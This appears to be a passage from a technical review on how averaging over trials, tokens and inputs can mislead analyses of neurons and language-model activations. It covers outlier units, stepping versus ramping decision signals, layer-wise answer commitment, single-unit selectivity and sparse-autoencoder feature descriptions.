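where $\Delta_j$ is again the change in the average strength of feature $j$. If 50 other features change by 1, they typically contribute 0.11 whether the researcher averages over a hundred inputs or a million. Suppose a set of deceptive answers mentions money more often than the honest answers do. A feature for, say, sarcasm could then appear to change between the two sets just because its direction overlaps with that of money.

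Using the difference of means itself as the readout direction mixes the features far more. If the target feature and 50 others all change by 1, the cosine between the difference and the target's direction is only about 0.14.

The estimate of 0.11 also assumes that overlaps are as often negative as positive. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studied toy models with correlated features and found that networks can arrange features that occur together so that they reinforce each other. This arrangement helps the network, since the presence of one such feature is evidence for the rest, but it makes a single feature harder for a researcher to isolate because the errors no longer cancel. If fifty overlaps of 1/64 are all positive, they add up to 0.78.

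A network can filter out weak interference with a ReLU. If it subtracts 0.3 from each reading and replaces negative results with zero, random interference of 0.11 almost always disappears, while a feature with strength 1 still gives about 0.7. Researchers can do the same, but they must do it on each input before averaging, just as neuroscientists compute power on each trial to detect induced activity. After averaging, a reading of 0.1 could come from constant interference or from a feature fully present on a tenth of the inputs.

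### Outlier dimensions

The estimates so far assume that all units have activations of about the same size. In real models, a few units have far larger activations than the rest on nearly every input, so they dominate any measure that sums over units.

Take two vectors with 4,096 units. In 4,095 of them, the values are independent with a standard deviation of 1, but the last unit is 100 in both vectors. Their cosine similarity is about

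$$\frac{100^2}{4095 + 100^2} = 0.71$$

although they have nothing else in common. The outlier makes up 71% of each vector's squared length. It also adds 0.024 to the mean over units, more than the 0.016 that all the other units together typically contribute.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five units drove the variation in cosine similarity between tokens in the later layers of older models. In layer 11 of BERT, removing one unit changed the similarities so much that the new values explained under 5% of the variation in the old ones. Such units may also have raised the similarities Fernando and Guitchounts measured between successive layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

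Other outliers, called massive activations, appear on only a few tokens, often the first. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that they occur in the same dimensions almost regardless of the input. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports two units in Qwen3-235B that exceeded 1,000 at the first token. Such large values can badly distort an average over tokens. If a unit is 1,000 at the first token and 1 at every other, its mean is about 101 in a text of ten tokens and 11 in a text of a hundred. A classifier given that mean could learn to recognise short texts. Leaving out the first token removes most of the problem.

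Qiu and colleagues also studied why some units stay large across nearly all tokens. RMSNorm divides every unit by the root mean square of the whole vector, so a large outlier shrinks all the other units. In the example with one unit at 100, the others shrink to 54% of what they would otherwise be. The model then multiplies each unit by a learned weight. In one model the researchers trained, most of these weights were close to 1, but the weight for the outlier fell as low as 0.004.

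With that weight, the outlier in the example would reach the next attention block or MLP as about 0.2. It made up 71% of the squared length in the residual stream, but would make up less than 0.01% of the squared length of what the next component receives. The outlier therefore acts almost entirely by changing the scale of the other units. Models seem to need this rescaling, though Qiu and colleagues do not know why. Training failed when they capped activations at 100 in a standard model. Adding a learned gate that could rescale units directly shrank the outliers and improved performance slightly.

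In the last layer, outliers often have a different function. Macocco and colleagues gave eight models the first 100 words of 50,000 Wikipedia passages and had them predict the next token. They counted a unit as an outlier if its activation was among the largest 1% in the layer on at least half of the passages. Then they set the outliers to zero.

| Model | Outlier units | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy, outliers at zero (%) | Distinct tokens predicted, intact | Distinct tokens predicted, outliers at zero |
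|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 8,029 | 1,821 |

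Setting the same number of random units to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In the first five models, the outliers make common words more likely to be predicted. Without them, the models predicted a wider range of tokens. With only the outliers left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. This effect hardly depends on the text. Even where Pythia-12B predicted "States", its outliers strongly favoured "the", but the other units outweighed them.

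The other three models do not fit this account. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outliers' contributions to the output nearly cancel, which explains why removing them did little. Removing the outliers from StableLM-2-12B greatly reduced its accuracy, but the model predicted fewer distinct tokens, so its outliers probably do something else.

Subtracting one condition's average from the other's removes the constant part of an outlier, but that part still affects the lengths and cosine similarities of the original vectors. Researchers can divide each unit by its standard deviation across inputs, as the t-statistic of AlKhamissi and colleagues effectively does. This stops large units from dominating, but it also magnifies units that barely vary and that later layers may hardly use. Measuring activations after the normalisation step, with the learned weights applied, puts each unit on the scale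 that the next part of the model receives.

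## Can an average show a pattern that occurs on no single input?

In the invented layer with units for questions, food and trains, the mean activation for questions was (3, 2, 2), which matched neither question. An averaged curve can mislead in the same way. Plotted against time or a model's layers, the average may rise smoothly even though every individual recording jumps.

### How jumps average to a ramp

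Suppose that on every trial a neuron fires 10 spikes per second up to some moment $\tau$, and 30 per second after it. If $\tau$ differs between trials, the average rate at time $t$ is

$$\bar{r}(t) = 10 + 20\,P(\tau \le t)$$

where $P(\tau \le t)$ is the share of trials that have already jumped. If the jump is equally likely at any time between 200 and 600 milliseconds, the average climbs in a straight line from 10 to 30. Halfway up it is 20, a rate that the neuron never has. A neuron whose rate climbed steadily on every trial would produce exactly the same average.

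*Buildup and bistability in auditory streaming as an evidence accumulation process* (Nguyen, Rinzel and Curtu, 2020) describes a case where the jumps are easy to observe. Fifteen people listened to a repeating pattern of two tones for 30 seconds at a time. People hear this pattern either as one galloping rhythm or as two separate streams, and switch between the two every few seconds. The participants pressed one of two buttons to show which they heard. With tones five semitones apart, the share of trials on which they reported two streams rose gradually from zero to 60% over about ten seconds, although each report was one or the other. An earlier model had treated each repetition of the pattern separately and averaged over trials. Nguyen and colleagues found that this model could not account for how long people heard the pattern one way before switching.

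### Steps or ramps in the parietal cortex?

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is a part of the monkey brain involved in planning eye movements. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots, some of which drift together to the left or right, and reports their direction by looking at a target on that side. While the dots move, the average firing rates of many LIP neurons ramp up or down, more steeply when more dots move together. Neuroscientists widely took this ramp to be a running total of the evidence. In their usual model, called drift-diffusion, the total follows a random walk with a steady drift, and the monkey decides when the total reaches a bound.

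In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) asked whether the ramp was an artifact of averaging. They took 40 LIP neurons whose averages ramped and fitted two models to their single-trial spikes. In the ramping model, the firing rate followed a random walk with drift until it reached an upper bound. In the stepping model, it jumped once, up or down, at a random time. The stepping model fitted better for 31 of the 40 neurons. By the usual standard, the evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in six.

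Latimer and colleagues also aligned the trials by the estimated time of the step instead of the start of the motion, which turned the averaged ramp into a jump. Aligning noisy recordings wherever a step fits best tends to produce a jump. They acknowledge that the jump alone does not rule out ramps.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart because researchers can only infer a neuron's rate from scattered spikes. If spikes arrive at random, the probability of exactly one spike in 50 milliseconds is 30% at a rate of 10 per second, 37% at 20 and 33% at 30. A single short window therefore gives almost no information about the rate, and which account researchers favor depends heavily on the details of the models.

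Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) disputed the result in a comment on the paper. They pointed to experiments in which monkeys answer as soon as they are ready. If neurons stepped when the decision was complete, averages aligned to the end of the decision should show the step clearly. The averages show no clear step, and on slow trials firing rates do not stay at a neutral level until the end. If neurons instead stepped at different times during the decision, each neuron should stop responding to new evidence once it had stepped. But in experiments that presented the evidence as a sequence of shapes, LIP neurons kept changing their rates by graded amounts, even for late shapes.

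Shadlen and colleagues also thought the comparison was unfair to the ramping model. The monkeys may have used only 70 to 300 milliseconds of a stimulus lasting 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, and may have started using it at different moments on different trials. The stepping model could jump at any time, but the ramping model had to start its ramp at a fixed time. In a *Response to Comment*, Latimer and colleagues replied that the criticism focused on extrapolations they had not made in their paper.

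*Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2016) identified a more specific fault. The ramping model allowed firing rates to drift down almost to zero, but real LIP neurons tend to level off at about 10 spikes per second. Zylberberg and Shadlen ran the original comparison on simulated neurons whose rates followed a random walk, and it correctly favoured ramping in 31 of 32 data sets. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated rates, the same comparison strongly favoured stepping.

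*Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (Zoltowski et al., 2019) later gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and a more flexible link between the random walk and the firing rate. The ramping model then accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model. For many of these neurons, though, the fitted random walk was very noisy. A random walk that moves far in a short time looks much like a step, so the two models may describe more similar behaviour than their names suggest.

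### Following single decisions

One way to reduce the effect of noise in a single neuron's spikes is to record many neurons during the same decision. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues did this in LIP in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2024), using probes that have thousands of electrical contacts and record from 384 of them at a time. Over eight sessions, they recorded 1,084 neurons from two monkeys, 54 to 203 at a time, during roughly 17,800 decisions about moving dots.

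At each moment, they reduced the activity to a single number, a weighted sum over neurons. They chose the weights in several ways. One set made the sum as close to a ramp as possible, and another followed the main direction of variation in the data. A third gave equal weight to the neurons that respond to one of the two targets, which were 9–21% of those recorded, and ignored the rest. The averages over trials rose smoothly, but the single-trial signals wandered up and down and spread apart. All the sets of weights gave similar results, so the pattern was not created by fitting the weights to a ramp.

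To test whether this wandering was a random walk, the researchers used trials with little or no consistent motion. As in the random walk across layers described earlier, the variance should then grow in proportion to the time since the start, and the correlation between the values at an earlier time $s$ and a later time $t$ should be

$$r = \sqrt{s/t}$$

The correlations in the data closely followed the predicted pattern after the researchers allowed for smoothing and for some variance from other causes. The variance also grew, but more slowly at later times, as they expected from a bounded process.

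This result counts against steady ramps. If each trial rose or fell in a straight line with its own slope, the correlation would be 1 for every pair of times. But steps could produce the same correlations as those observed. Suppose each trial jumps by $h$, up or down with equal probability, at a time $\tau$ that is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period. The variance at time $t$ is then $h^2 P(\tau \le t)$, which grows in proportion to $t$. The covariance between times $s$ and $t$, where $s < t$, is $h^2 P(\tau \le s)$, because only trials that have jumped by time $s$ contribute. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives $\sqrt{s/t}$ again.

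The wandering traces are better evidence against a single step shared by the whole population. They cannot exclude steps in individual neurons. The signal is a sum over neurons, so neurons that step at different times would together produce a gradual rise. Latimer and colleagues had raised this possibility, and the modelling study *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* also discusses stepping neurons in a population that ramps.

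The departures from the average predicted behaviour. Steinemann and colleagues analysed trials with weak motion on which the monkey took at least 670 milliseconds to respond. Even among trials with the same motion, a higher signal predicted that the monkey would choose the target on the side opposite the recording site, and choose it sooner. Both relationships grew stronger as the decision progressed. Averaging over trials keeps the drift but removes the part of the signal that helps explain why identical stimuli lead to different choices.

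Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, avoided choosing between steps and ramps in advance. They studied a different area, the dorsal premotor cortex, while two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard had more red or green squares. Their model describes each decision by one hidden variable $x$, which moves like a ball on a hilly surface while noise pushes it about:

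$$\dot{x} = -D\,\frac{d\Phi}{dx} + \sqrt{2D}\,\xi(t)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the height of the surface, and $\xi(t)$ is random noise whose strength is set by $D$. A straight slope would give drift-diffusion, while deep hollows would give long waits and sudden jumps. The researchers used the spikes to estimate both the shape of the surface and a separate curve for each neuron relating its firing rate to $x$.

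They fitted 216 neurons one at a time, and the fit converged for 184. The surface was consistent across neurons. It sloped almost evenly from the starting point towards the correct choice, with a single barrier on the way to the wrong one, which matches neither steps nor simple ramps. The neurons' averaged firing rates differed greatly, and many did not ramp. In the model, the neurons follow the same decision but respond to it differently. For example, if a neuron fires most when $x$ is halfway to a choice, its firing rate will rise and then fall.

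Genkin and colleagues also tested whether neurons recorded together share one value of $x$ on each trial. They estimated $x$ from all neurons but one, then used that estimate to predict the remaining neuron's spikes. In one monkey, this prediction was better than one based on the neuron's own average for the same choice and difficulty. In the other, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. The population models were fitted without access to the monkeys' choices, and predicted those choices with a median accuracy of 90% in the first monkey and 73% in the second.

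These results do not settle what single LIP neurons do, since the premotor cortex may work differently. But the averaged ramp was informative in both areas. In a random walk with drift, the average follows the drift exactly, apart from the effects of the bound. For correct choices in the premotor cortex, the smooth average corresponds to a smooth slope. Hamilos, Spedicato and colleagues (2021), in *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity*, describe another informative ramp in mice trained to wait at least 3.3 seconds after a cue before licking for juice. Average dopamine signals, grouped by when the mouse licked, rose steeply before early licks and slowly before late ones.

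### Smooth curves across layers

The same argument applies to a language model, with layers in place of time. Suppose each prompt's answer becomes readable at a single layer, where its measured probability jumps from 0 to 1, and this layer is equally likely to be any from 10 to 20. The average probability is then 0.09 at layer 10, 0.55 at layer 15 and 1 at layer 20. It rises by 0.09 per layer, as if the model gradually became more certain, although this doesn't happen on any prompt.

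Averaging cannot, however, make gradual rises look sudden. The average's rise at any layer is the mean of the single curves' rises there, so it can't exceed the mean of their steepest rises. If no single curve gains more than 0.1 in one layer, neither can the average. A sudden rise in an average is therefore better evidence about single prompts than a gradual rise is.

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, studied five models answering multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. They used the tuned lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into token probabilities through a map trained for that layer. Averaged over questions, the probability of the model's final answer rose abruptly, at similar layers whether the answer was right or wrong.

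They also recorded a commitment layer for each question, the layer from which the leading answer stayed the same. These layers clustered in similar places for right and wrong answers. A commitment layer does not show how abrupt a change was, because an answer can take the lead when its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.35 or from 0.05 to 0.95. The question-by-question data did show that commitment layers tended to be later for wrong answers in nearly every combination of model and dataset. This difference was hard to see in the averaged curves, and most of the correlations were below 0.3.

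Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, reports an even sharper change. Four models answered 2,256 factual questions with 62 possible answers, such as countries and cities. For each answer, Rana averaged the residual stream over the questions that received it, and called the result the answer's centroid. A new question counted as readable at a layer if its activation lay nearest the centroid of the answer the model went on to give. In Llama-3.1-8B, the readable share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, so at least 39% of the questions became readable at that layer.

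But a yes-or-no measure can show a jump even when the activation changes steadily. If an activation moves steadily from one centroid towards another, the nearest centroid switches all at once at the halfway point. Rana also measured the ratio of the distances between centroids to the scatter of questions around them, which involves no yes-or-no test. On a logarithmic scale, the two layer steps around the jump accounted for 16% to 32% of the total rise in this ratio, compared with the 5% to 13% expected from steady growth. The change speeds up there, but most of it happens at other layers.

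The jump came 47% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, 62% through Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-1B, and 71% through Qwen2.5-7B. Averaging the four models by relative depth would spread these jumps over a quarter of the network. Pooling tasks can also spread out jumps that happen at different layers. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), answers first became readable mostly between layers 22 and 36, depending on the task and model.

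A definition based on an average can also single out a layer that has no special role. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) defines the layer in its title as the one where the average rank of the model's eventual answer improves most, and interprets it as the point where the model commits to that answer. But some layer always has the largest improvement. If prompts committed evenly between layers 10 and 20, sampling noise would decide which of those layers had it. The size of the improvement and how often the rank changes there on single prompts would show whether the name is justified.

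### Different distributions behind one score

Summary scores can hide differences between inputs too. Suppose that a classifier separates senseless sentences from plausible ones with an AUC of 0.75, so that a random senseless sentence outscores a random plausible one three times in four. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, this could mean that every senseless sentence scores 0.95 standard deviations higher than it would if it made sense. Or half the senseless sentences could score above every plausible one, while the other half score just like plausible ones. The AUC is then

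$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

The two classifiers would behave very differently in use:

| | Small shift on every sentence | Half separated perfectly, half at chance |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Senseless sentences caught with 1% false alarms | 9% | 50% |
| False alarms needed to catch 90% | 63% | 80% |

The best AUC in *In Machina N400*, 0.723, has the same ambiguity. It could come from a shift of 0.84 standard deviations on every violation, or from perfect detection of 45% of the violations and chance performance on the rest. The second explanation would suggest that particular nouns drove the result. A histogram of the scores, or a separate AUC for each noun, would help distinguish the two explanations.

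### Responses that do not line up

Averages over inputs usually assume that the same token position, or the same millisecond, means the same thing each time. If a response has the shape $s(t)$ but arrives $\delta$ tokens late with probability $p(\delta)$, its average is

$$\bar{x}(t) = \sum_{\delta} p(\delta)\, s(t - \delta)$$

which is lower and wider than the response itself, although the area under it is the same.

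*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* shows that such a response can last a single token. The 2026 study aligned 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B at the token where each answer committed to a particular fact. The probability on the correct fact averaged 0.92 at that token in correct answers and 0.77 in wrong ones, and it was almost zero at every other token.

If the answers had been lined up by their first word, and the commitment token had been equally likely to fall on any of ten positions, the averages would have been about 0.09 and 0.08 at each of those positions. The plot would have shown a low plateau ten tokens wide instead of a spike.

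Uneven timing can also create a difference between conditions. Suppose a response of size 0.9 always falls on token 10 in one condition, but falls equally often on tokens 9, 10 and 11 in another. The average then peaks at 0.9 in the first condition and 0.3 in the second, so the second response looks a third as strong even though it is the same size on every input.

### A trend that reverses when groups mix

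An average over token positions changes its membership as shorter texts end. In this invented example, a model writes equal numbers of short and long answers, and the activation of one feature falls steadily in both:

| Token position | Short answers | Long answers | Mean over answers still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 20 | (ended) | 6 | 6 |

The mean rises from 4 to 6 between tokens 10 and 20 only because the short answers, which had low values, have ended. The feature falls in every answer that continues. Steinemann and colleagues faced a similar problem, because monkeys finish easy decisions sooner. They attribute part of the levelling-off in their averaged ramps to trials dropping out as they near the bound. To relate the signal to behaviour, they used only trials that lasted well beyond the measurement period, so the same trials contributed at every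 time point.

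## Does recording single units avoid these problems?

Recording one neuron or artificial unit at a time avoids summing signals that may cancel. But researchers still have to summarize how the unit responds, and they usually do this by averaging over trials.

### Tuning curves

*Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* defines a neuron's tuning curve as a plot of its average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. For a neuron in the visual cortex, researchers might show stripes at many angles, many times each, and average the spike counts for each angle. They usually label the neuron with the angle at the curve's peak.

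This label can mislead even when the curve is accurate. Suppose the average rate is 30 spikes per second at the preferred angle and falls to a background of 5 along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 degrees. Turning the stripes from the preferred angle to 5 degrees away lowers the rate only from 30 to 28.6, but turning them from 15 to 20 degrees away lowers it from 20.2 to 15.3. The neuron is therefore more informative about small changes 15 degrees away from the angle it is labeled with than at that angle.

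A neuron's response on a single trial can differ greatly from its tuning curve. *Functional triplet motifs underlie accurate predictions of single-trial responses* reports that in the mouse visual cortex, tuning curves described the average responses of tuned neurons well (mean R² of 0.70) but explained only a small fraction of the variation between trials. Neurons sometimes responded strongly to directions they did not prefer, and weakly or not at all to their preferred ones. Most responses were weaker than the mean. How well the average represents single trials also differs between neurons. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* measures the mismatch with a ratio, which was 0.31 for one cat neuron and 0.87 for another.

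A neuron's tuning curve can also change. *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* cites experiments in which the preferred stimulus shifted or the curve changed width. If the peak drifts between trials, averaging widens the curve, just as it widens responses that arrive at different times. For example, if a bell curve has a standard deviation of 15 degrees and its peak drifts with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the averaged curve has a standard deviation of 25 degrees.

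A language model's units do not drift in this way, but their average response to a category still hides variation between texts.

### A microprocessor with known wiring

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and other early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, in enough detail for a simulated copy to run video games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, with access to the state of every transistor.

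In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording lesioned a simulated microprocessor by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each of three video games still drew its first frame.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) The 186 transistors belong to small general-purpose circuits, such as adders, so a neuroscientist who concluded that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong. A different set of games would probably give a different list. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation.

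Next they computed tuning curves, treating each switch from off to on as a spike and plotting each transistor's recent switching rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single peak. But none of the five examples in the paper is directly related to the pixel's brightness. Their tuning probably arose because both brightness and switching changed from one stage of the game to the next.

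They also added up the switching within patches of the chip, to imitate the signals that electrodes pick up from small regions of the brain. The summed signals looked much like brain recordings, and different regions had their own rhythms. These rhythms reflected real repetition in the chip's activity, but they were by-products of the computation and revealed little about what the chip was computing.

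Some of the analyses did find real parts of the design. A method that looks for a few patterns shared by all the transistors recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Still, Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods fell well short of an engineering student's understanding of how instructions control registers and adders, which consist of logic gates. They already had all the data, so collecting more would not have helped.

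One objection is that brains differ from processors. Jonas and Kording agree that neurons are slower, work in parallel on a far larger scale, have many more inputs and are the product of evolution. But they argue that the chip should be the easier case, because it has one type of transistor, no randomness and no hidden parts, and they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. Their argument is more convincing for tuning curves and rhythms than for lesions. In the chip, 44% of transistors were essential to all three games, but brains have more redundancy, so we can infer little from the lesion counts about how much single neurons matter. In either system, though, researchers can make the mistake of naming a part after the task that fails without it.

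### Two units that track number

Single-unit analysis has worked well in some artificial networks. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) examines how a network predicts "greets" or "greet" when another noun separates the verb from its subject. The network was an LSTM, an older type that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward, with 1,300 units in two layers. The researchers set each unit to zero in turn and tested whether the model still gave the correct verb form the higher probability.

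Removing one unit clearly lowered accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing another did so only when it was singular. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash marks a fall of less than 10 points.

| Test | Intact | Plural unit removed | Singular unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets the guy | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
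| Mixed sentences from real text | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Guessing would give 50%, so without the relevant unit the model could barely do the task on the hard sentences. The singular unit's effect did not show up in the mixed set, where the average includes many sentences the model can handle without it. Lakretz and colleagues take this as a reason to use carefully constructed sentences.

They also worked out how the units store number. An LSTM unit updates its memory $C$ at each word $t$ by the rule

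$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$$

where $\tilde{C}_t$ is the new information, and the "gates" $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1. With $f_t$ near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, the unit keeps its old value and ignores the current word. A third unit was active from the subject to the verb, and its connections to both number units pushed their gates towards these settings. "Cars" therefore did not overwrite the number of "boy".

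The rest of the network also represented number, but less reliably. A classifier trained on all the other units could identify the subject's number at first. After "cars", its AUC fell to about zero, meaning it was consistently wrong, because those units now represented the number of the latest noun. Removing ten of these short-range units made the model worse on easy sentences.

The paper's plots of unit activity are averages over all sentences of a type, but its argument also relies on the lesions and the connection weights. The architecture probably helped too, because each LSTM unit has its own gates, which favors storing information that needs protecting in individual units. The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have no comparable role.

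### Selectivity and importance

Researchers often look for important units by looking for selective ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this shortcut in networks that classify images. They measured a unit's selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. A score of 1 means that the unit is active for only one class.

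Morcos and colleagues then disabled units and measured how much the network's errors increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Early units often detect features such as edges, which many classes share, so a unit could be very selective for one kind of edge and still have a low class-selectivity score. Morcos and colleagues caution that they tested selectivity for classes and that other features might behave differently.

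The researchers disabled units by setting them to zero, after finding that fixing units at their average activation did more damage. These units output exactly zero on many inputs, so the average may be a value they rarely take, which could explain the difference.

Importance was also measured by an average, accuracy over all classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) shows that removing one unit can sharply reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. With 1,000 equally common classes, a loss of 30 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.03 points. Removing the five most informative units for a class cut accuracy on that class by about 28%, while removing random units made almost no difference.

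*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that disabling units shows whether a trained network relies on selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them. To address this, Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes. The networks did not need class selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse.

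### Looking for better units

Recording single units can also mislead because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a neuron is equally active for legal contracts and football scores. A researcher who tests it only on contracts, poems and recipes will get a clean tuning curve that peaks at contracts and doesn't show the response to football scores.

Sparse autoencoders, like the one Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o, are an attempt to find units with a single meaning. If networks store features in superposition, those units are directions rather than neurons. The autoencoder approximates each activation vector $a$ as

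$$\hat{a} = b + \sum_j s_j f_j, \qquad s_j \ge 0$$

and learns both the directions $f_j$ and a rule for computing their strengths $s_j$ from $a$. The standard version minimises

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j s_j$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the total strength of the features so that only a few are active on any input. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Training minimises the average of this sum over many activations, so a feature that rarely occurs may not get its own direction.

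The resulting features are often easier to interpret than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* examined 50 random neurons and 50 random autoencoder features from Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. In an automated comparison of 100 of each, the features were significantly more interpretable.

A feature can be interpretable without being a unit the network itself computes with. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder stays random. When a classifier could use five features to detect a property, the partly random versions were only 3–8% worse. A large dictionary of random directions will include some that overlap with almost any property, so success at such a test is weak evidence that training found the right directions.

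### Fifteen features for names

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, checked what autoencoder features do in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Munigety trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on layer 9's output at the last token of 2,000 such prompts.

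For each of 16 names, Munigety compared every feature's average activation when the name was the answer with its average when the name was the repeated one. Each name had at least one feature whose average was much higher, by 28 or more, when the name was the answer. A natural label for such a feature would be, for example, "Mary is the recipient."

Together, though, the fifteen most name-selective features explained only 30.7% of the variance in the activations, while the full autoencoder explained 99.7%. Some of the remaining variance must reflect the place, the object and the order of the names, which also varied. Describing the activation as "the recipient is Mary" therefore leaves out more than two thirds of the variance.

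The features only partly affected the answer. The gap between the scores of the right and wrong names was about 3.8, and removing a feature narrowed it by an average of 0.67 on prompts where that feature's name was the answer. With all fifteen removed, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. This is not very surprising, because the ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so most of the fifteen are probably inactive on any one prompt.

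Selectivity was again a poor guide to importance. Across ten features, the ratio between a feature's two average activations correlated at −0.56 with the effect of removing the feature. With so few features, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time. The ratio is also unstable when the smaller average is close to zero. If the averages are 30 and 1, for example, lowering the 1 to 0.1 raises the ratio from 30 to 300. Removing the feature for "Sid", which had a ratio of 321, had a small effect, but so did removing the feature for "Dan", which had the lowest ratio, 5.3.

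Munigety then reworded the prompts ("it was Tom who handed a book to"). The features remained about as active, but the average effect of removing one fell by more than half. So a feature can remain a reliable detector in a setting where it has lost much of its influence on the answer. On names outside the original set, three other features were the most active. The original selection had missed them because it compared averages for only 16 names.

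### From examples to a description

An autoencoder identifies its features only by number. To describe a feature, researchers usually collect texts on which it is active and ask a language model what the texts have in common. The description therefore depends on which texts they collect.

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens in a dataset, strongly on 50 that are all in legal contracts and weakly on 950 in many kinds of formal writing. The ten strongest examples all come from contracts, so a description based on them will be "legal contracts". Ten examples chosen at random from the 1,000 will include a contract only about 40% of the time, so the description will probably be "formal writing". *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work that found this pattern in practice. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were concise and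 specific but missed much of a feature's activity. Random examples covered more contexts, and examples drawn from each level of activation could make the description too broad.

Their own experiments tested how stable the scores of such descriptions are. One language model described each feature from ten texts, drawn at random from the 100 texts that activated the feature most. Another predicted the feature's activations from the description alone, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The experiments repeated the draw five times. In the small model Pythia-160M, the choice of texts accounted for 59% of the variance in the scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

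Average scores stayed fairly steady between draws, but the ranking of features changed. The ten best-explained features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average. The wording of the descriptions remained similar, so much of the instability may come from scoring them on so few texts.

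Even a good sample may not reveal what triggers a feature. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) studies transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate what an MLP does to its input. One feature in Gemma-2-2B was active on texts with no clear common pattern. The researchers traced which earlier tokens had contributed through the attention heads and found that the feature responded to things the text had already mentioned or had marked with words like "the" or "this". Another feature was active on the word "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect was to make the model write phrases like "based on".

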